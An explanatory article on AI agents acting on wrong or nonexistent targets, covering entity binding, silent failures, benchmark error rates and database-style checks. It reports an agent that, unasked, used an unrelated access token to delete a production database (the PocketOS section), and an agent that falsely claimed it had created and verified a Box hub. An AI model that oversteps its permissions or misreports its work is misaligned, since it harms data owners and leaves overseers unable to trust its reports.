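# Catching AI agent actions aimed at nonexistent or misidentified targets

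## How an agent names the thing it acts on

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks, such as sending messages, editing files, booking meetings and changing customer records. Each of these actions has a target, such as a particular person, file, account or order. These targets are called entities. People refer to entities by name or description, but software mostly identifies them by codes, so an agent has to find the code that matches what the person said. It can get this wrong even if it does everything else correctly.

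Suppose an employee types "email Alex the launch document" to an office assistant. The company has two Alexes, Alex Chen on the launch team and Alex Kumar in customer success, and two files with "launch plan" in the title, one of them out of date. The assistant could email the wrong Alex or send the wrong file. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) explains this sort of error using almost the same request and the same two Alexes.

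### From the request to the changed data

The model only writes text, so it cannot send an email itself. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, each call also has an id, which lets the surrounding program match the result to the call. This program, called the harness, is ordinary code that reads the call, runs it and returns the result. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It receives a description of the tool before the call and the result afterwards, but not the tool's code.

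Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness adds the output of each call to the text the model has already received, then queries the model again. This goes on until the model writes a message to the user in place of another call. For the request about Alex, the calls might be these:

1. `search_people(name="Alex")` returns two records: Alex Chen, launch team, `u_2071`, and Alex Kumar, customer success, `u_3350`.
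2. `search_documents(query="launch")` returns two more: `doc_614`, last edited in March, and `doc_884`, last edited this week.
3. `send_email(recipient_id="u_2071", attachment_id="doc_884")` puts a message in Alex Chen's inbox and a copy in the employee's sent mail.

The agent searches for the words "Alex" and "launch", but its email call contains only codes. Between those steps, the model chose one of two people and one of two files. "Alex" is a reference, and the link the agent makes between a reference and one particular entity is a binding. The email call contains the results of both choices but not the alternatives, so a program that inspects only this call cannot detect that there was a second Alex.

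The harness is a natural place for a check because calls pass through it on their way to other software, but it does not always control what happens next. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, covers only the built-in shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Keys, identifiers and systems of record

Each record in a database table has a key, such as `u_2071`, which is a value that no other record in that table shares. An identifier is, more broadly, any code that refers to exactly one entity. The system of record is the store an organisation treats as authoritative for a given kind of fact, such as the staff directory for employees. Other programs often keep copies of that data, which can be out of date.

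An identifier is unique only within its own system. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives the example of a factory temperature sensor that appears as `TT-4201` in the engineers' drawings, `%IW64` in the machine controller and `ReflowZone4` in the production software. Without a table that links the three names, an agent treats them as separate sensors.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* explains why tool designers often use names instead of codes. Models handle names far more reliably than long strings of letters and digits, and Anthropic found that replacing such strings with readable labels reduced hallucinations when Claude retrieved data. But a name may fit several people, so the usual compromise, as in the example, is to search by name and then act using an identifier that fits only one. The same guide recommends testing agents on requests that mention only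 "Jane", which leave the agent to work out who she is, and rates a simpler request that supplies `jane@acme.corp` as a weaker test.

### Two errors

The agent in the example can pick a wrong target in two ways. It can name a nonexistent target by writing an identifier that belongs to nobody, such as `u_2017` when the directory has `u_2071`. *StateMirror* (2026) sorted coding agents' mistaken calls and found that a missing file or path is typical. The agent can also take a wrong-entity action, such as writing `u_3350` and sending the launch plan to Alex Kumar, a colleague with a working address whom the employee did not mean.

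Both differ from choosing the wrong tool. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates choosing an irrelevant or nonexistent tool from using wrong or fabricated argument values. Suresh Babu and Indukuri combine the two questions, which gives four outcomes. The examples here continue the request about Alex.

| Tool | Entity | Outcome | Example |
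|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Successful action | Emails the plan to Alex Chen |
| Right | Wrong | Entity binding failure | Emails the plan to Alex Kumar |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong tool | Books a meeting with Alex Chen |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong tool and wrong entity | Books a meeting with Alex Kumar |

Entity binding failures are easy to miss in testing. If an evaluation checks only that the agent called the right tool with well-formed arguments, the email to Alex Kumar passes.

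Suresh Babu and Indukuri also define the failure formally. They write an action as *a* = ⟨*t*, *B̂*, *x*⟩, where *t* is the tool, *B̂* is the set of bindings the agent made and *x* is everything else, such as the text of the message. Let *t*\* be the correct tool, *e*\* the entity the user intended and *ê*(*a*) the entity the agent chose. Then:

EntityBindingFailure(*a*) = **1**[ *t*(*a*) = *t*\* and *ê*(*a*) ≠ *e*\* ]

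The expression equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When a request names several entities, a single wrong binding makes the action a failure, so choosing the right Alex but wrongly choosing the March document still counts as one. Requests that name more entities are therefore riskier. An agent that gets each binding right 95% of the time, independently, gets two right about 90% of the time and four right about 81% of the time.

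Read literally, the formula covers both errors, because an invented identifier also differs from *e*\*. The errors differ in whether *ê* exists in the system at that moment, which a program can check with a lookup. The program cannot look up *e*\*, because no table records which entity the employee meant. Researchers can calculate the formula only because they write down the right answer for each test task in advance.

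If the employee works with both Alexes on the launch, and neither the request nor the data favours one of them, the target is truly ambiguous and the agent should ask the user. Suresh Babu and Indukuri, who tested five models on 60 office tasks, count any email sent in that situation as unsafe, even if it happens to reach the right person. A search that returns only one Alex can also be misleading, because the employee may mean an outside contractor named Alex who is not in the directory.

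### Clean and silent failure

The two errors also have different consequences. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), a study of checks on shell commands and code edits, sorts the outcomes of actions into three classes. In a success, the action has the effect it should have. In a clean failure, the software refuses the action or the action does not apply, and the agent gets a message saying so. In a silent failure, the action takes effect on the wrong target and no error appears.

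An action on a nonexistent target usually fails cleanly because there is nothing to act on. The mail program looks up `u_2017`, finds no record and returns an error. The harness passes the error to the model, which can search again. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a common standard for connecting models to software, says that a call with an unknown or expired identifier should return an error that names the problem, so that the model can recover. The Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to the standard, applies the same reasoning to invalid arguments.

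With `u_3350` the lookup succeeds. The program delivers the message and returns the same confirmation it would have for Alex Chen, and the agent tells the employee that the document is on its way. Remedies triggered by an error, such as a retry or a rollback, never start. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit for tools. A program can check a tool's name against a list of existing tools, but it cannot detect arguments borrowed from elsewhere if they fit the tool's format.

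When an agent gets an identifier slightly wrong, the way the system assigns identifiers can affect whether the agent reaches the wrong target or none at all. Suppose a shop numbers its orders in sequence and has reached 50,000. Nearly every number below that belongs to an order, so an agent that writes 48231 for 48213 will probably open another customer's order. With long random codes, almost all possible values are unused, so a mistyped code will almost always match nothing. The Model Context Protocol recommends opaque identifiers partly because visible structure encourages guessing. Line numbers in a file are especially prone to wrong-target errors because every number up to the last is in use. Althoubi found that edits addressed by line number went silently wrong after the file had shifted by one line.

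A missing target does not always cause an immediate error. Some commands create whatever is missing. An agent that means to add a line to `launch.txt` but directs the output to `lanuch.txt` gets a new file with the misspelt name and no error. Many databases offer an "upsert", which updates a record if it exists and inserts one if it does not, so a wrong customer number can create a new customer. A mail server may accept a message to an outside address before anyone knows whether the mailbox exists, so the notice of non-delivery can arrive after the agent has reported success.

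Searches are another exception, since many systems answer a query about a nonexistent thing with an empty list. Chethan describes an agent that had to show quality problems at a factory's bonding station. The station's identifier was `S4`, but the agent queried the database for `BOND-1`. The query returned no rows, so the agent reported that the station had no failures, although it had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week. Nothing in the database changed, but a manager who read the summary would have been misled. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls the broader problem a "silent API failure", meaning a response that looks successful but does not answer the request.

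A service that doesn't recognize a value in a query may return nothing, or it may ignore the value and return results anyway. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent variants of one query to a commercial people-search service. The service found 28,417 people with the job level `vp` and none with `vice_president`. When they wrote the company size as `51-200` instead of the expected `51,200`, the server dropped the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

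Li and Guo then repeated the exercise with services from 27 vendors. Where the published description stated the permitted values in a form a program could check, bad values produced an error in all 111 cases. Where it stated them only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. Li and Guo work for Monid, the company whose platform carried the calls, and the sample is limited to the services available there. Still, the result suggests that designers have to build clean failure into a system.

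An action aimed at the wrong entity occasionally fails cleanly by luck. For example, the launch plan's sharing settings might exclude customer success, which would block the email to Alex Kumar even though somebody wrote that rule for another purpose.

### Checks, and how to score them

Data engineering has long dealt with missing and mismatched records, and it supplies three kinds of checks. A constraint check tests an action against fixed rules and current data before it runs. For example, a rule might require every recipient to be in the directory. Entity resolution decides which stored record, if any, a name or description refers to. A grounding check tests whether each value in an action comes from the user's request or from data the agent has read. It is meant to catch invented IDs, names, timestamps or URLs, which *Agent-Diff* (2026) calls "parameter hallucination".

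The mistyped `u_2017` would fail both the constraint check and the grounding check. Alex Kumar's `u_3350` would pass both, because the record exists and the agent read it in the search results. Only entity resolution addresses which of the two Alexes is meant, and it can also produce the wrong match.

Any of these checks can miss a bad action or raise a false alarm by flagging a correct one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 have a wrong or nonexistent target, and a check flags 125. If 80 of the flagged actions are bad, the other 45 are false alarms, and the check has missed 20 bad actions.

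- Recall is the share of bad actions that the check catches: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of objections that are justified: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
- The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of good actions that the check objects to: 45 out of 900, or 5%.

Precision can fall sharply even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions are bad, the same check catches 8 of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly six warnings in seven are mistaken. Users who see so many mistaken warnings may start to ignore them. Precision can therefore be higher on a test set than in everyday use. In Althoubi's collection of shell commands, four in five are invalid by design, while an agent in everyday use would normally get far more of its commands right.

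## How often agents act on the wrong target or a nonexistent one

The value of a check depends partly on how often agents get the target wrong. Researchers have measured this for coding agents and for agents doing simulated office work, where they can record every action. Most of their figures are for nonexistent targets, which are easier to count than misidentified ones because they usually cause errors. Many of the figures come from models that are one or two years old.

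### Coding agents

The largest count is in *StateMirror*, which studies 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in open-source Python projects. The researchers took the runs from a public collection of 80,036 and kept at most one failed and one successful run for each bug. They looked for calls based on false assumptions about the files or software the agent was working with. For example, a script might try to import `DVC` from the `dvc` package, which contains nothing by that name.

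Software first picked out calls that had raised an error. Two people then independently checked each of these calls against the files as they were when the call was made, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 mistaken calls out of 120,801, or about one in 13.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Calls | 107,308 | 13,493 |
| Runs with at least one mistaken call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
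| Mistaken calls as a share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Average number of mistaken calls in affected runs | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Failed runs contained more of these mistakes than successful runs, partly because they were longer, averaging 30 calls compared with 16. The difference in mistakes per call was much smaller.

Wrong or missing paths made up 43.3% of the mistaken calls, and missing Python packages or names made up another 41.9%. Most of the rest were badly formed tool calls, which are not targeting errors. About 3.4% of all calls had a path error, meaning they pointed to a file or folder that did not exist. In most of those cases, the agent had given the path to its file editor.

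To estimate how many steps and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) agents needed to recover, the researchers followed 1,606 episodes. Each began with a mistaken call and ended if the agent correctly reached what it was looking for. They left out file editor errors because agents rarely repeated the same editor command. Agents recovered in 1,120 episodes, taking a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. The mean was about 35,000 tokens, so some recoveries used far more than the median.

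In the other 30.3% of episodes, the agent never retried the call and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. The missing target may not have caused all of these failures, since an agent that has misunderstood a project is more likely both to fail and to name things that do not exist.

The models behind these runs were much weaker than today's. Nebius, a cloud computing company, created the collection to train coding agents. According to its paper *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, the later rounds mostly used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two 2024 models that Nebius had trained further on earlier runs. A model that Nebius trained on the data solved 19.2% of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing problems.

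*StateMirror* also tested a newer but smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its detector, which checks calls against the agent's files before they run, flagged mistakes in 79 of 475 runs, or 17%. In a separate trial on 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it raised 50 warnings over 3,829 actions, and 46 of the flagged actions failed. Both results are well below the rates in the older runs, but the comparison is unreliable because the detector counts only mistakes it can recognise. On a test set, it missed 28% of the mistakes that people had confirmed.

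These figures exclude edits to the wrong file when that file exists, because such edits raise no error. Nebius's data hints at how often agents look in the wrong place. Across the full collection, the agent opened at least one correct file in 83% of successful runs but only 40% of unsuccessful ones. In many of the remaining runs, it presumably edited the wrong files or made no edits. The measure is rough, since the agent opened no correct file in 17% of successful runs.

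### Office tasks

*Agent-Diff* tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. About two-thirds of the tasks left out identifiers that the agent needed, so it had to look them up. The researchers also made some requests deliberately vague and added records that the agent could confuse with the right ones.

They then had a language model label the errors in 3,955 runs. It found parameter errors in 43.3% of them, with rates ranging from 24.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 80.9% for Llama 4 Scout. This category combines made-up values with every other misuse of a parameter, so these figures don't measure how often agents invented targets. In one run, for example, gpt-oss-120b had to give an issue high priority, which Linear stores as 2, but it guessed 3.

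The researchers' separate category for hallucination, which covers 36.8% of runs, is also too broad to give such a rate, but it includes a clear example of a nonexistent target. Gemini 3 Flash opened a direct-message channel in Slack and received the ID `DUPUX56JRI2`. Two steps later it used `D01L06A7W3N`, an ID it had made up, and got the error `channel_not_found`.

In another run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a Box "hub" called Model Evaluations and add some files to it. Working without documentation, it tried to add the files to a collection it had never created. The software returned empty values instead of an error, and the agent reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. With documentation for Box, the same model completed the task. Across the benchmark, giving models the relevant documentation reduced the share of runs with hallucinations by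 21 percentage points, so measured rates depend heavily on what the agent knows about its tools.

*Agent-Diff* can also catch wrong-entity actions because it compares the whole database before and after each run. A task fails if anything changed that should not have, even if the agent also did what the user wanted, so a message to the wrong colleague should count as a failure. Without documentation, models passed between 29% and 76% of the time. Wrong-entity actions therefore affected at most about a quarter of the best model's runs, and probably far fewer, since agents also failed for other reasons, such as skipping a step.

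In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze earlier agent runs at points where an agent is likely to go wrong, then asked each model for its next action. Another model judged whether the action relied on invented or misread information. The table shows how often the models' actions did in four kinds of situation.

| Situation | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks the agent a question it has no information to answer | 27% (DeepSeek-chat) | 50% (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.3 70B) |
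| An earlier action did not have the expected effect | 21% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 56% (Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B) |
| The goal is impossible, for example because a form lacks the field to fill in | 35% (DeepSeek-reasoner) | 65% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| The instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 5% (DeepSeek-reasoner) | 49% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

The DeepSeek results are incomplete because some of the tests were too long for those models.

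In one test of the first kind, an agent asked a colleague for the list of people at a meeting. The colleague asked which department had organised it, but the agent did not know. As the agent, DeepSeek-chat answered "Engineering" anyway, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

In a test of the second kind, the agent acted on the wrong entity. It had to message two employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click did not work. The agent carried on as though the chat had opened and sent Mark's password to Mike. The agent's plan had both names right, and the current chat was visible on the page.

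These rates are high partly because Zhang and colleagues chose situations that tend to cause mistakes. The rates measure how often a model fails in those situations and give little indication of how often the situations come up. The labels are also approximate, since the judge agreed with human reviewers on about 76% of a 160-case sample.

The password test took place in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated software company that Xu and colleagues built to test agents. They had earlier reported that an agent there could not find the colleague it needed to ask on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A check that looked up the recipient by name would then have found the wrong person. In *WorkBench*, another office benchmark from 2024, Styles and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks and that agents' errors included sending emails to the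 wrong people.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote while the data still seemed to be lost.

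According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk on PocketOS's hosting service, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

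The volume held production data that customers relied on. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had records of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume ID.

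A lookup could have corrected this guess. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes one query that lists a project's volumes and another that gives details of a volume in a specific environment, such as staging or production. Running both queries should have shown that the volume was in use in production.

The public accounts leave open exactly how the agent misjudged its target. It may have mistaken the production volume for a staging one, which would make this a wrong-entity action. Or the two environments may have shared a volume ID, in which case the agent picked the volume it intended but misjudged what deleting it would affect. In both cases, a check that the ID existed would have passed. The agent had already made a mistake by deciding to delete something without being asked.

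Railway published its own version of events. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab and Crane disagree on other points:

- **Tokens:** Crane wrote that Railway gave every token full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious.
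- **Backups:** Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed all the recent backups. Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

Railway recovered the data. It also changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and users can undo them in the meantime. Its website already had this delay, but the agent had bypassed the website.

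Independent reporting supports the outcome more than the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* summarises Crane's account but warns that some details come from the chatbot. That warning applies especially to the guess about staging. The agent wrote its explanation afterwards, when asked, and such an explanation may not match what led to the action.

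### Why nobody knows the overall rate

Nobody can calculate how often agents in everyday use act on a wrong or nonexistent target, because neither the number of mistakes nor the total number of actions is public.

Lists of AI incidents include some of the mistakes but don't show how many actions agents took in total. Fifty mistaken deletions would be a terrible record if agents had carried out 1,000 deletions, but a very good one if they had carried out ten million. Entries can also become out of date. One entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-written summary that still mentions "significant data loss".

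Dramatic incidents are more likely to become public. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Other incidents attract almost no attention. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum that received no replies, johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted a disk with about 400 MB of database backups and left an empty one in its place.

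Silent failures may never be reported. If the launch plan goes to Alex Kumar by mistake, Kumar may assume the message was intentional, or ignore it. Even if somebody notices, they may resend the document to the right person without reporting the mistake.

A company that searched its own logs for errors would mostly find actions on nonexistent targets. Suppose its agents make 2,000 targeting mistakes, of which 1,500 involve nonexistent targets and 500 involve the wrong entity. If the logs contain errors for 1,450 of the nonexistent-target mistakes and users report 10 of the wrong-entity ones, wrong-entity actions will appear to make up less than 1% of the mistakes when they actually make up 25%.

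Counts from logs can also overstate the number of nonexistent targets. *StateMirror* built a test set for its detector by searching records of failed runs for keywords and error messages. Reviewers confirmed that only 1,401 of the 2,508 actions it kept, or 56%, were based on a false assumption about the environment. One misunderstanding can produce several errors if the agent keeps trying the same missing path. Some failed lookups are not mistakes, such as when an agent checks that a filename is free before creating a file.

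To measure directly how often agents act on the wrong target, a company would have to randomly sample completed actions and ask users whether each reached the target they meant. This would be slow if such mistakes are rare. At a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 actions would contain only about five mistakes.

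## Checking that the target exists

A program can stop most actions on nonexistent targets by looking up the target before the action runs. Databases have enforced rules like this for decades, from "an order number is a whole number" to "a refund cannot exceed what the customer paid". Rules that use more information catch more mistakes, including some actions on the wrong entity.

### Six kinds of rule

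Suppose a customer logs in to a shop's chat service, where an agent handles refunds. Her customer number is 7316. She writes, "My headphones arrived broken. Please refund order 48213." The correct call is:

`issue_refund(order_id=48213, customer_id=7316, amount=59.00, reason="damaged")`

The shop has had 50,000 orders and numbered them in sequence from 1.

The weakest rules concern type and format. If an order number must be a whole number of up to five digits, the agent cannot write `headphones` in that field, but it can still write 84213 even if no such order exists.

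Rules about permitted values require the agent to choose from a list. For example, a shop might accept only "damaged", "late" and "unwanted" as reasons for a refund. When there are few possible targets, a list can also stop the agent from acting on one that doesn't exist. A tool might accept only `staging` or `production` as the place to make a change.

When there are too many targets to list in the rule, a database can use a foreign key, a column whose values must match keys in another table. If the refunds table has a foreign key to the orders table, the database will not store a refund for order 84213, which does not exist. But a foreign key does not catch an update aimed at a missing row. If the agent tries to mark order 84213 itself as refunded, an SQL database changes nothing and reports that it updated zero rows, without an error.

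Other rules check several fields together. The shop can require the order to belong to the customer named in the refund, for instance with a foreign key on the order and customer numbers together. If the agent writes 48231, which is another customer's order, the refund fails even though the order exists. This catches a wrong-entity action without anyone having to judge what the customer meant.

The ownership rule works only if the two numbers come from different sources. If the agent opens order 48231 by mistake and copies the customer number from that record, the pair will match. The shop should therefore take the customer number from the login. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a lookup tool based on a similar idea. The tool returns an ID only if the user has supplied a street that matches the record.

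Rules about current state check the action against the record as it stands. The shop might require that the order has arrived, has not already been refunded and cost at least as much as the refund. These rules stop a refund for the wrong order only if that order breaks one of them.

Finally, a rule can limit how many records an action may change. An agent that writes its own database commands might leave out the order number and mark all 50,000 orders as refunded. *Soteria* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents' plans, requires deletions and updates to contain `WHERE`, the word that introduces the condition for selecting rows. It checks only for the word, so a command whose condition matches every row would also pass. It is safer to run the command provisionally, count the changed rows and undo the change unless the count is exactly one. This also catches a missing order, because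 the count is then zero.

The table shows the first rule that would catch each mistake.

| The agent's mistake | What is wrong | First rule to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id="headphones"` | A description in place of a number | Type and format |
| `reason="broken"` | Not on the shop's list | Permitted values |
| `order_id=84213` | No such order | Foreign key |
| `order_id=48231` | Another customer's order | Order must belong to customer |
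| `order_id=47902` | The customer's own order, already refunded | Current state |
| An update with no order number | Changes all 50,000 orders | Limit on records |
| `order_id=48077` | The customer's own order for speakers costing 85.00 | None |

The speaker order passes the checks because it belongs to the customer, has arrived, and cost more than the refund. Nothing in the shop's data shows that it is the wrong order.

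### Where to put the rules

According to *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026), most databases enforce only some of these rules themselves, generally unique keys, foreign keys and checks on a single row. The application, the program that people normally use to change the data, usually enforces rules that span several tables or require counting. The SQL standard has had a general command for such rules since 1992, but Oracle's is the only major database system Kalumin and Deshpande know of that supports it, and it does so with limitations.

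An agent that sends commands straight to the database bypasses the application's rules, and the database may lack even simple rules of its own. *LLM-FK* (2026) notes that real databases often lack foreign keys because their structure has changed, their data came from an older system, or developers left the keys out for speed.

Asking the model to apply the rules itself is unreliable. Kalumin and Deshpande gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra a database structure and asked them to write commands that add or change data. The tasks involved six unwritten rules, such as a limit of five students per adviser. None of the 60 commands checked any of them. When the prompt stated all six rules, the results were:

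- 40 commands included a condition that would prevent a forbidden change but raise no error;
- 15 checked the rule and raised an error if the change would break it;
- 4 had no check;
- 1 response was empty.

The 40 silent commands would protect the data, but an agent could still report a change that never happened. The experiment did not test whether targets existed, and the researchers read the commands without running them.

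A harness can enforce rules that a tool's software does not. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on an airline benchmark whose cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not that the airline's policy allows it to be cancelled. They added four small programs, which they call gates. Before each change, the gates read the booking data and either allow the call or refuse it and return a reason.

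With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the gate that blocks forbidden cancellations, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, so designers need to measure each gate separately. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules.

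These figures measure policy breaches, not how many wrong bookings the gates caught. One of the four gates concerns the target more directly. It blocks changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session. *Soteria* has a similar rule for orders. The agent finds out that an order doesn't exist when it tries to read it, but an agent with the wrong order can satisfy the rule by reading that order before changing it.

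### How full the identifier space is

An existence check catches an invented identifier only if no record happens to use it. Let *M* be the number of possible identifiers and *N* the number in use. If the agent picks an identifier at random, the chance that it belongs to a real record is *N*/*M*, so the check catches a share of:

1 − *N*/*M*

There are 100,000 five-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. With 50,000 orders, half of the numbers are in use, so the check catches only half of the order numbers made up at random. Longer identifiers make the check much more effective.

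| Form of identifier | Possible values | Random inventions caught, with 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Five digits | 100,000 | 50% |
| Eight digits | 100 million | 99.95% |
| Random 128-bit code | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | All but about 1 in 7 × 10³³ |

The ownership rule has a similar effect because it reduces the number of records that can pass. If customer 7316 has four other orders, only four wrong numbers out of 100,000 will pass, compared with nearly 50,000 when the order just has to exist.

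But agents' mistakes are often not random. An agent that gets one digit of 48213 wrong can produce 45 different numbers. Because the shop has used every number up to 50,000, only five of the 45 belong to no order: 58213, 68213, 78213, 88213 and 98213. The check therefore catches 11% of these mistakes, compared with 50% of random numbers. If the agent copies a complete number from the wrong search result, that number belongs to a real order, so the check misses the mistake however long the identifiers are.

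Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes: it invents 20 numbers at random, gets one digit wrong in 30, and copies 50 from the wrong record. With the shop's numbering, checking that the target exists would catch about 13 of these mistakes. With random 128-bit codes, the check would catch all 50 of the invented and miscopied ones, although models miscopy long codes more often.

Agents usually have to use the software's existing identifiers. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists examples from public documentation. Ticket and issue numbers often count upwards. Many messages and database records have identifiers based partly on creation time, and others have mostly random ones. An existence check is therefore less likely to catch a wrong ticket number than a wrong random code, even within the same company, because the wrong number is more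 likely to match another real ticket.

A check digit, which a program calculates from the other digits, can help when identifiers have to stay short. Under the Luhn formula, which payment cards use, order 48213 becomes 482133. If an agent swaps two digits and writes 482313, the check fails because 48231 needs a final 5. The formula catches every single-digit error and almost every swap of neighbouring digits. It also rejects nine out of ten random numbers.

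A program can test a check digit without looking anything up, which is useful for accounts held at another bank. Check digits also help when the program can do a lookup, because they leave gaps between valid numbers, so a mistyped number is less likely to match another real one. The shop's 50,000 orders would use 5% of the million six-digit numbers, and no two would differ by just one digit. But a check digit cannot detect a correctly copied number that belongs to the wrong order.

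### What existing checkers catch

A program can read an order number from a labelled field and look it up. Coding agents' actions are harder to check because a command can depend on things that don't appear in it. For example, a command that runs a Python script depends on the script, every package the script imports, and particular names inside those packages.

*StateMirror*, whose study of coding agents' mistakes supplied the largest count in the previous section, finds these dependencies in two main steps. The first, extraction, reads the command and any script it would run, and lists their assumptions. For example, the line `from dvc import DVC` assumes that the package `dvc` is available and that it contains something called `DVC`. The second step, probing, tests each assumption against the agent's files and installed software without running the action. The tests depend on the operation,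 since reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one generally requires only its parent folder. If *StateMirror* cannot work out or test an assumption, it lets the action through.

The researchers tested it on the set of 2,508 actions mentioned earlier, which come from failed runs of four coding agents. *StateMirror* caught 1,011 of the 1,401 mistaken actions and raised 64 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.722. The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

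F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*StateMirror* scored 0.817. The best of three language models that judged the same actions, Qwen3.7 Plus, scored 0.604.

F1 is a poor guide here because more than half of the test actions were mistaken. A program that flagged every action would score about 0.72, well above all three models. The researchers tested a similar approach that treated every extracted assumption as false without looking anything up. It scored 0.728 but flagged 90% of the good actions, compared with 6% for *StateMirror*. Still, *StateMirror* beat all three models on both precision and recall, so its lead does not depend on F1. But the models had a harder task because they had to judge from a summary of the files and could not look anything up.

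The lookup is fast as well. *StateMirror* took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, while the models took about 15 to 18 seconds.

In 288 of its 390 misses, it failed before looking anything up, because it had not extracted the assumption from the code or command or had not reconstructed the file the agent was working on. Faulty probes caused only 13. Recognising more of what an action depends on would therefore help more than adding lookups. For example, following imports two levels further into the project's own code caught eight more mistakes but added 11 false alarms.

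On mistakes from successful runs, recall fell to 0.532. Many of these mistakes involved temporary files or properties of Python objects that exist only while a program is running, which *StateMirror* cannot detect beforehand. Excluding those cases, it caught 254 of 321 mistakes (79%). Precision was 0.989, but this means little because only 43 of the 866 test actions were not mistakes.

Althoubi's checker for shell commands shows more clearly which checks produce false alarms. It checks whether a command's syntax is valid, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program accepts the options given. The shell itself can do the first two checks. For the third, the checker compares the options with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual.

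Althoubi built a test set of 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones, with the invalid ones divided equally among four kinds of error. The syntax and program checks caught every case of bad syntax and every missing program, with no false alarms. These two kinds make up half of the errors only because Althoubi made the four groups equal in size. The two checks would catch a much smaller share of the errors made by an agent that often misspells options and rarely breaks the syntax.

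Adding the option check raised the catch rate to 95.8%, but the checker also flagged 10.0% of valid commands. Every false alarm involved a real option that was missing from the extracted list. Althoubi reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% by ignoring options with one dash and several letters, which are hard to interpret. This didn't lower the catch rate in the test because none of the invalid commands had an error in that kind of option, but real agents may make such errors. Althoubi suggests blocking a command when the syntax or program check fails, but only warning the agent about a suspicious option.

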